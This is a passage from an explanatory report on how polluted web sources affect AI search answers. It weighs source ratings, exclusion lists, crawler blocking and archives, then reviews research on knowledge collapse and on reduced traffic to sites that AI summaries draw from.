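An AI company could also use ratings to filter sources before its model answers. In NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection*, leading chatbots repeated false narratives 20% of the time, while a model with two of NewsGuard's data filters never did. It debunked the claims or reported that reliable sources didn't support them. The result is promising, but NewsGuard was testing a product it sells. If the claims came from its own database of falsehoods, the filters had a large advantage. A fuller test would use claims that the company hadn't seen and would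 include true ones, to measure how many correct answers the filters prevent.

### Exclusion lists

GDI proposes a narrower measure, a regularly updated list of sites that researchers have traced to hostile states. AI companies would keep those sites out of their search results. When GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude, the number of answers whose searches returned a listed site fell from 30 of 34 to one. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference that GDI considers too small to mean anything.

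A test of this size could easily miss a change of 20 percentage points, so it doesn't show that exclusion is useless. The result was probably weak because a claim from TASS is often available on dozens of unlisted sites. Removing the original can even make matters worse if a copy doesn't mention where the claim came from, because users who see TASS cited can at least tell that the claim comes from the Russian government.

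### Who decides which sources are reliable?

If an AI company built one firm's scores into its search tool, that firm would influence what millions of people read. The usual reply is that search engines already make such decisions by rules they don't fully publish, while NewsGuard shows subscribers the reasons for each score. This is a good argument for displaying ratings but a weaker one for silent filtering, because readers can ignore a displayed score they disagree with but won't know when a chatbot has dropped a site.

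Another objection is that NewsGuard has a commercial interest in its findings. It audits chatbots, reports alarming failure rates and sells ratings as a remedy. Its audits could still be right, but an AI company thinking of buying the ratings should first run its own test.

Critics on the American right also accuse rating firms of political bias. NewsGuard has given the *Washington Post* 100 points and the conservative channel Newsmax 20. The company replies that it applies nine apolitical criteria. The gap could come from biased raters or from real differences in how the two outlets correct errors and separate news from opinion, so it can't settle the dispute alone. A better check would be to have people with different politics score the same outlets separately and compare the results. NewsGuard has revised its ratings both up and down. In 2019 it withdrew its verdict that the British site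 MailOnline was unreliable, and in 2024 it cut the *New York Times* from 100 to 87.5 for not separating news and opinion clearly enough. These changes count against a fixed bias, but they also show that the ratings depend heavily on judgement.

GDI's proposal avoids part of this problem because it selects sites by their ties to hostile governments, not by their opinions. Someone still has to decide which governments count as hostile. Gathering evidence that links a site to a state may also take months, while the site's operators can register a new address in minutes.

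### Filling the gaps

Adding a reliable page avoids most of these disputes because nobody has to suppress anything. It works best when one organisation knows the answer and can easily publish it. For example, a small brand could state on its website that it has no shop in Latvia, and *Cureus* could have named bixonimania in its retraction notice.

The evidence for this approach is encouraging but indirect. Good coverage seems to have kept Pravda links out of many of the answers that Alyukov and colleagues collected, and it may have corrected what several chatbots said about bixonimania. But Full Fact's articles didn't stop every chatbot from repeating misinformation.

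Reporting costs money, and AI companies could help to pay for it. NewsGuard now offers a chatbot that uses only sources the company rates as generally reliable, about 12,000 of the 36,000 it has assessed. NewsGuard says the service compensates publishers. Payment gives publishers a reason to admit AI crawlers, but it doesn't necessarily fill data voids. If an AI company pays a newspaper one cent each time an answer uses one of its articles, and 2,000 people ask whether Russia has captured a particular village, the newspaper earns $20, far less than the reporting costs. Paying per citation also rewards publishers for writing whatever AI systems are likely to cite, which is the business model of GEO. A fixed fee for covering a region or a language would suit neglected subjects better.

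### Does blocking AI crawlers leave worse sources behind?

Many newspapers block AI crawlers because they don't want to supply free material to a product that may replace them. This could favour state media, as FDD fears. For example, if six newspapers and four state outlets cover a story and four of the newspapers block the crawler, the chatbot can choose from two newspapers and four state outlets. The state outlets' share of the available sources rises from 40% to 67%, even though they have published nothing more.

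It is unclear whether this happens often enough to harm many answers. In spring 2026, the sites that Google's AI Overviews cited were on average more credible than those in its ordinary results. But this is weak evidence about other companies, because a newspaper that blocks Google's main crawler also disappears from ordinary search, and few newspapers can do without that traffic.

Blocking crawlers probably does the most damage where only one or two reliable publishers exist, as with local news or languages with few speakers. If a large American newspaper blocks a crawler, its rivals usually have the same story, but if a small town's only independent newspaper does, the remaining sources may be the mayor's website and a machine-written summary. Researchers could measure the effect by asking an AI system the same questions with and without the blocked publishers' articles in the corpus.

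Some AI companies, including OpenAI, use one crawler to collect training text and another to find pages for search. A newspaper can block only the training crawler, which keeps its reporting available for answers without supplying it to train the next model. The newspaper may still lose readers who are satisfied with the answer, so the choice depends partly on whether the AI company pays.

### Text from before 2023

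Libraries and web archives hold text that chatbots can no longer pollute. If an archive captured a page before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a person almost certainly wrote it, although some software-generated spam and automatic translation is older. The archive's capture date is more reliable than the date on the page, which anyone can falsify. To keep the collection trustworthy, its operators have to prevent later changes and store copies in more than one place.

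Such an archive lacks current facts, such as who leads OpenAI today, and old text isn't necessarily true. A system restricted to it would repeat medical advice doctors have since abandoned. The archive is more useful as a second source to compare with the live web. A chatbot that finds several recent articles about bixonimania could search the archive and discover that no earlier medical text mentions it. For a supposedly familiar eyelid condition, that would be a good reason to look more closely at who first described it, though it wouldn't prove a hoax, since doctors also describe new diseases.

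## What happens to the knowledge people share?

AI answers drawn from a polluted web could damage what a society knows in three ways. Many people could receive the same error from a few systems, the range of facts and views they see could narrow, and people could stop writing and checking the pages that the answers depend on. The clearest change so far is that people visit sources less often when an AI system answers for them. Predictions that shared knowledge will collapse come from mathematical models and depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

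### One error, many readers

Suppose 100 neighbours want to know whether salt is safe for a lawn, and every source has a 5% chance of being wrong. If each neighbour consults a different, independent source, about five will kill their grass, and the others can explain why. If they all ask one chatbot that always gives the same answer, there is a 5% chance that everybody is misled and a 95% chance that nobody is. The expected number of dead lawns is the same in both cases, but when the chatbot is wrong, no neighbour has the right answer to correct the others.

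*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare a single global AI system with several that each specialise in one place or subject. The specialised systems improve learning in every case the paper covers. Replacing them with the global system leaves people worse informed about at least one thing.

Real chatbots fall between these extremes. They draw on different sites and often make different claims about the same topic, so an error in one won't necessarily appear in the others. The exceptions are data voids, such as the one that Germain's hot dog story filled for both ChatGPT and Google.

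### A narrower range of claims

Knowledge can also narrow even when every answer is correct. A chatbot might always give the same valid explanation for the fall of the Berlin Wall and never mention the others. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that the range of valid answers a model offers should be assessed separately from its accuracy. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds a political concern, that the issues people consider important depend partly on which facts they encounter most often.

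In October 2026, Cawley (2026), in *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity*, reported that a "vicious cycle" could cause global knowledge collapse. The research behind the report measured the diversity of answers but didn't test for a cycle. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, wording each request in 200 different ways. Software split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. If a fraction $p_i$ of the claims on a topic belong to group $i$, the diversity score is

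$$D=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that makes four different claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 85% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time, it scores 1.8.

| Source of the claims | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Average model, without retrieval | about 940 |
| Average model, with retrieval | about 1,600 |
| First 20 Google results | about 2,330 |
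| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
| First 40 Google results | 3,110 |

Google scored 18.7% higher than GPT-5 for variety of information, which means GPT-5 scored 15.7% lower than Google. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reversed the comparison, announcing that even GPT-5 provides at least 18.7% less varied information than Google. Google's lead also depends on using 40 pages, since GPT-5 scored higher than the first 20.

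Wright and colleagues consider the Google scores underestimates, because 40 pages cover only a small part of what the web contains on a topic. But the comparison favours Google by giving all 40 pages equal weight, when people mostly open the ones near the top. The score counts distinct claims whether or not they are true, so a page of invented details would raise it.

In the study, diversity has risen since 2023 in three of the four model families, which is the opposite of what a vicious cycle would produce. Retrieval raised the average model's score by about 70%. The researchers warn that this benefit could disappear if machine-written text comes to dominate the pages that models retrieve, and their simulations of models retrieving their own articles show how that might happen. Druck and Smith note that writers who all rely on Google's top results cause a similar narrowing without AI, although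 AI makes derivative pages much cheaper to produce.

Some knowledge is already underrepresented. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English version significantly more for five countries and the local version more for none. A fact that appears only in local-language sources is therefore less likely to reach someone who asks a chatbot in English.

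### When narrow knowledge is cheaper

Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information that people have available and think worth seeking. His model represents the knowledge on a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to learn by traditional means, learn from AI at a lower price, or learn nothing.

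Traditional learning draws a random point from the whole curve. AI draws only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out about 42% of the curve. Public knowledge is a smoothed version of the 100 most recent draws. Its distance from the truth is

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\int\left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2dx}$$

where $p$ is the public curve and $q$ the true one. The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. People earn more the further their draw moves the public curve towards the truth, so unusual knowledge pays well once it has become scarce. They can't foresee these rewards, but they learn from earlier rounds which kind of learning has paid better.

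After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage and 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper. This is Peterson's main result, that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth. With a 50% discount, the distance was 0.40. (The paper calls this 3.2 times as far, but its own distances imply about 4.4.)

A 20% discount is a modest assumption, since a chatbot can summarise in a minute a book that takes ten hours to read, but leaving out 42% of the curve is a much harsher one. Peterson finds a minimal effect when AI omits only ideas more than two standard deviations from the average, which make up about 5% of the curve. People can also limit the damage by noticing quickly that unusual knowledge has become valuable.

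The collapse worsens over generations only under a further assumption, that each generation mistakes what the previous one knew for everything there is to know. Without this assumption, public knowledge loses some of its tails once and then stays stable. Libraries and archives make the assumption less realistic, at least for people who use them.

### When good advice discourages learning

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Their model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of one's own case, such as a patient's symptoms. People learn mainly to solve their own problems, but this also adds a little to general knowledge. For example, a programmer who fixes a rare bug might post the solution on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. If an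 AI agent fixes the bug instead, the programmer has less reason to learn anything, and nobody posts the solution.

General knowledge also goes out of date. If $X_t$ is the stock of general knowledge in period $t$, $C_t$ is what people's learning adds and $\Sigma^2$ measures how fast the world changes, then

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{X_t+C_t}+\Sigma^2$$

For example, with $\Sigma^2=1/3$, contributions of 0.5 per period keep the stock at 1. If AI permanently halves contributions to 0.25, the stock gradually falls to 0.75 and stays there.

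In the full model, contributions then fall further. With less general knowledge, studying one's own problem is less useful, so people make even less effort, and the stock of general knowledge shrinks again. Whether this spiral stops depends on the elasticity of effort, $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%.

When the stock is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to $X^2$, while the effort people make is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$, so the stock recovers if the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is below 4 and keeps declining if it is above 4. For example, if the stock falls to a tenth of its size, maintaining it takes a hundredth of the effort. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls only to a tenth, which is more than enough for a recovery. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to a thousandth, and the decline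 continues.

Above that threshold, a society can get stuck with no general knowledge at all, and a sufficiently accurate AI makes this inevitable. But an elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that a 10% smaller reward cuts effort by about a third. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate the elasticity for any real group. Acemoglu and colleagues expect effort to be less elastic in fields such as medicine, where professional standards require years of training whether or not an AI system could help.

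They also examine what happens when they relax other assumptions:

| Change to the model | Effect on general knowledge |
|---|---|
| Elasticity below 4 | Falls as AI becomes more accurate, but a society can't get trapped at zero |
| AI also helps people pool what they know | Still dwindles as AI becomes more accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough |
| AI produces some general knowledge itself | Can fall to a low level, but not to zero |
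| Even a little effort adds a lot to general knowledge | The trap requires an elasticity above 4 by a wider margin |

The third change matters most in fields where software can verify a result, such as formal mathematics, because AI can add reliable knowledge there without human help. It matters least for questions that somebody has to go and look to answer, such as whether an army has captured a village.

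In the model, knowledge of one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. This assumption is often too strong, since a patient can benefit from the right pill without understanding the disease. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects to the model's assumptions that everyone in a given period is identical and that generations never overlap, and argues that correcting them would change the results about stability. In reality, an older programmer who learned without AI can still teach a younger one.

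In the model, an intermediate level of AI accuracy is best. The MIT Stone Center summarises the policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. That would mean deliberately giving some patients worse advice now to protect knowledge later, which is hard to justify without evidence that the elasticity is near 4. Better sharing of human knowledge always helps in the model. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, also prefers this remedy and stresses that catastrophe isn't guaranteed.

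The AI in the model causes harm because it is accurate enough for people to rely on, so the harm can occur even if every page is true. Retrieval pollution could therefore reduce this harm or add to it. Errors that people notice would give them a reason to keep learning for themselves, while errors they miss would leave them misinformed as well as dependent on the AI.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues with a similar result. The simulation builds on Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off on average, because copied knowledge becomes outdated and fewer people learn anything new. Adding an AI system that learns from the population doesn't change this. The population does better when people relearn something for themselves after a copied answer fails. This depends on noticing the failure, which is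 easy when bad advice kills a lawn, but a wrong date in a history essay may never cause any trouble.

### Are people visiting and contributing less?

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

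The overviews may not have caused all of this difference, because Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle. The difference remained after the Pew Research Center controlled for the query's length and wording, but these only roughly indicate what someone wanted. Pew also collected the results pages in April, after the searches took place, so some people counted as having seen an overview may not have seen one.

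An experiment in Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) gives better evidence of cause. For two weeks early in 2026, 1,065 Americans used a browser extension that hid AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group and left Google unchanged for another. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews were hidden. The overviews therefore cut clicks by 38%, a figure the researchers revised to 39.8% in June, according to PPC Land. On other searches, the two groups clicked equally often.

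Google has argued that the remaining clicks are more valuable to websites. But the experiment found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they opened or how quickly they left, ProMarket reports. The participants were paid volunteers using Chrome on desktop computers, so the effect on phones may differ.

The loss for Wikipedia appears smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but didn't bring them to Germany until 2025. For the rest of 2024, average visits from search were 15.7% lower than in the months before the American launch for the English articles, and 10.8% lower for the German ones. Since the German articles declined without overviews, most of the English decline probably had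 other causes, such as the time of year. The researchers attribute a fall of 5.45% to the overviews, or 4.82% when they compare English with French. That is about 100 million visits a month.

The effect may well be larger now. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google has since extended the overviews to more than 100 countries. It also seems to show them more often. They appeared for 18% of searches in Pew's March 2025 data and 42% in the early 2026 experiment, although the two groups of users weren't directly comparable.

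Fewer visits can lead to less new material in two ways. Commercial publishers lose advertising and subscriptions, while Wikipedia loses readers who might have become editors. Neither the experiment nor the Wikipedia study measured whether anyone wrote less as a result.

The evidence on contributions is older. Kallel cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the site's decline to programmers asking AI tools instead, citing 2024 research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. The loss to public knowledge depends on which questions disappeared. If they were mostly beginners' questions that the site had already answered, little was lost. But if nobody discusses a new bug on the site, future programmers and models will have no discussion of it to find there. Activity on such a site can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as stricter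 moderation.

The evidence that people write less for Wikipedia is weaker than the evidence that they read it less. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that after ChatGPT's launch, articles similar to ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles did. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, who co-wrote that study, cite it as showing a decline in both reading and writing, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe its evidence on editing as weaker.

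Some sites gain activity from AI search. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which AI Overviews increased both comments and commenters on Reddit, perhaps because the overviews link there so often. The extra comments don't necessarily add knowledge, since marketers also have a reason to post on sites that AI systems retrieve from.

When Google News became unavailable in Spain, traffic to Spanish publishers fell, even though newspapers had worried that the service would take their readers. But Google News mostly sent people to the articles, whereas an AI Overview can answer the question on the results page. The experiment suggests that this difference matters.

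### Do readers check what they are told?

Readers rarely open the sources. In Pew's data, people clicked a cited link on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. The true figure may be slightly higher, because Pew collected at most three cited links per overview.

Readers often don't need to check an AI overview, since someone looking up a film's running time, for example, loses little by trusting it. But if 10,000 people see an overview that misrepresents its source, at a click rate of 1% only about 100 will open a cited page, and not all of them will compare it with the answer.

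It is less clear whether an AI answer changes people's beliefs more than a list of links does. Wright and colleagues cite experiments by Melumad and Yun (2025) in which people who learned about a topic from a language model gained a shallower and less original understanding than those who used ordinary search. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that writing with a language model can shift the writer's opinions. Both effects could make a false answer more damaging, but neither study tested whether people believe a falsehood more readily when a chatbot states it than when a web page does.

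AI search might also divide people instead of making them all think alike. Peterson cites a study by Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), which found that search tools built on language models can reinforce a user's existing opinions by responding to clues in the wording of the question. Answers could then vary widely across a society while each person sees only a narrow range of them.

### The case for optimism

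AI answers help if they are better than what people would otherwise have read, and sometimes they are. The sites AI Overviews cited in spring 2026 were somewhat more credible than those ordinary search returned, and chatbots did better than ordinary search in NPR's test of foreign propaganda. Someone who would have opened the first link and believed it may be better off asking a chatbot.

The convenience of AI answers is harder to demonstrate. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, people who lost their AI Overviews said information was just as easy to find and rated the results just as highly. People who kept the overviews may still have saved time without noticing, or received better answers than they would have found alone, which the survey didn't measure.

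An error that one system gives to everyone is also easier to correct than the same error in a million printed books, because the company can change or remove the answer for all its users at once, as Microsoft did after NPR's test. If the company acts on reports, only one of the 100 people who open a source has to notice the mistake and report it.

AI also makes checking much faster. At five minutes per claim, one person working full time would need about four years to check the 98,020 claims that Xu and colleagues had a language model check. A newspaper could use similar software to check its articles before publishing them, and a search engine could check its answers before showing them.

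Comparing an answer with the page it cites takes little work and helps most when the AI system has misread the page. If the page itself is wrong, a program can discover this only by finding better evidence elsewhere. That evidence is usually already online for an established fact, but a doctor or reporter still has to produce it for a new disease or a disputed village.
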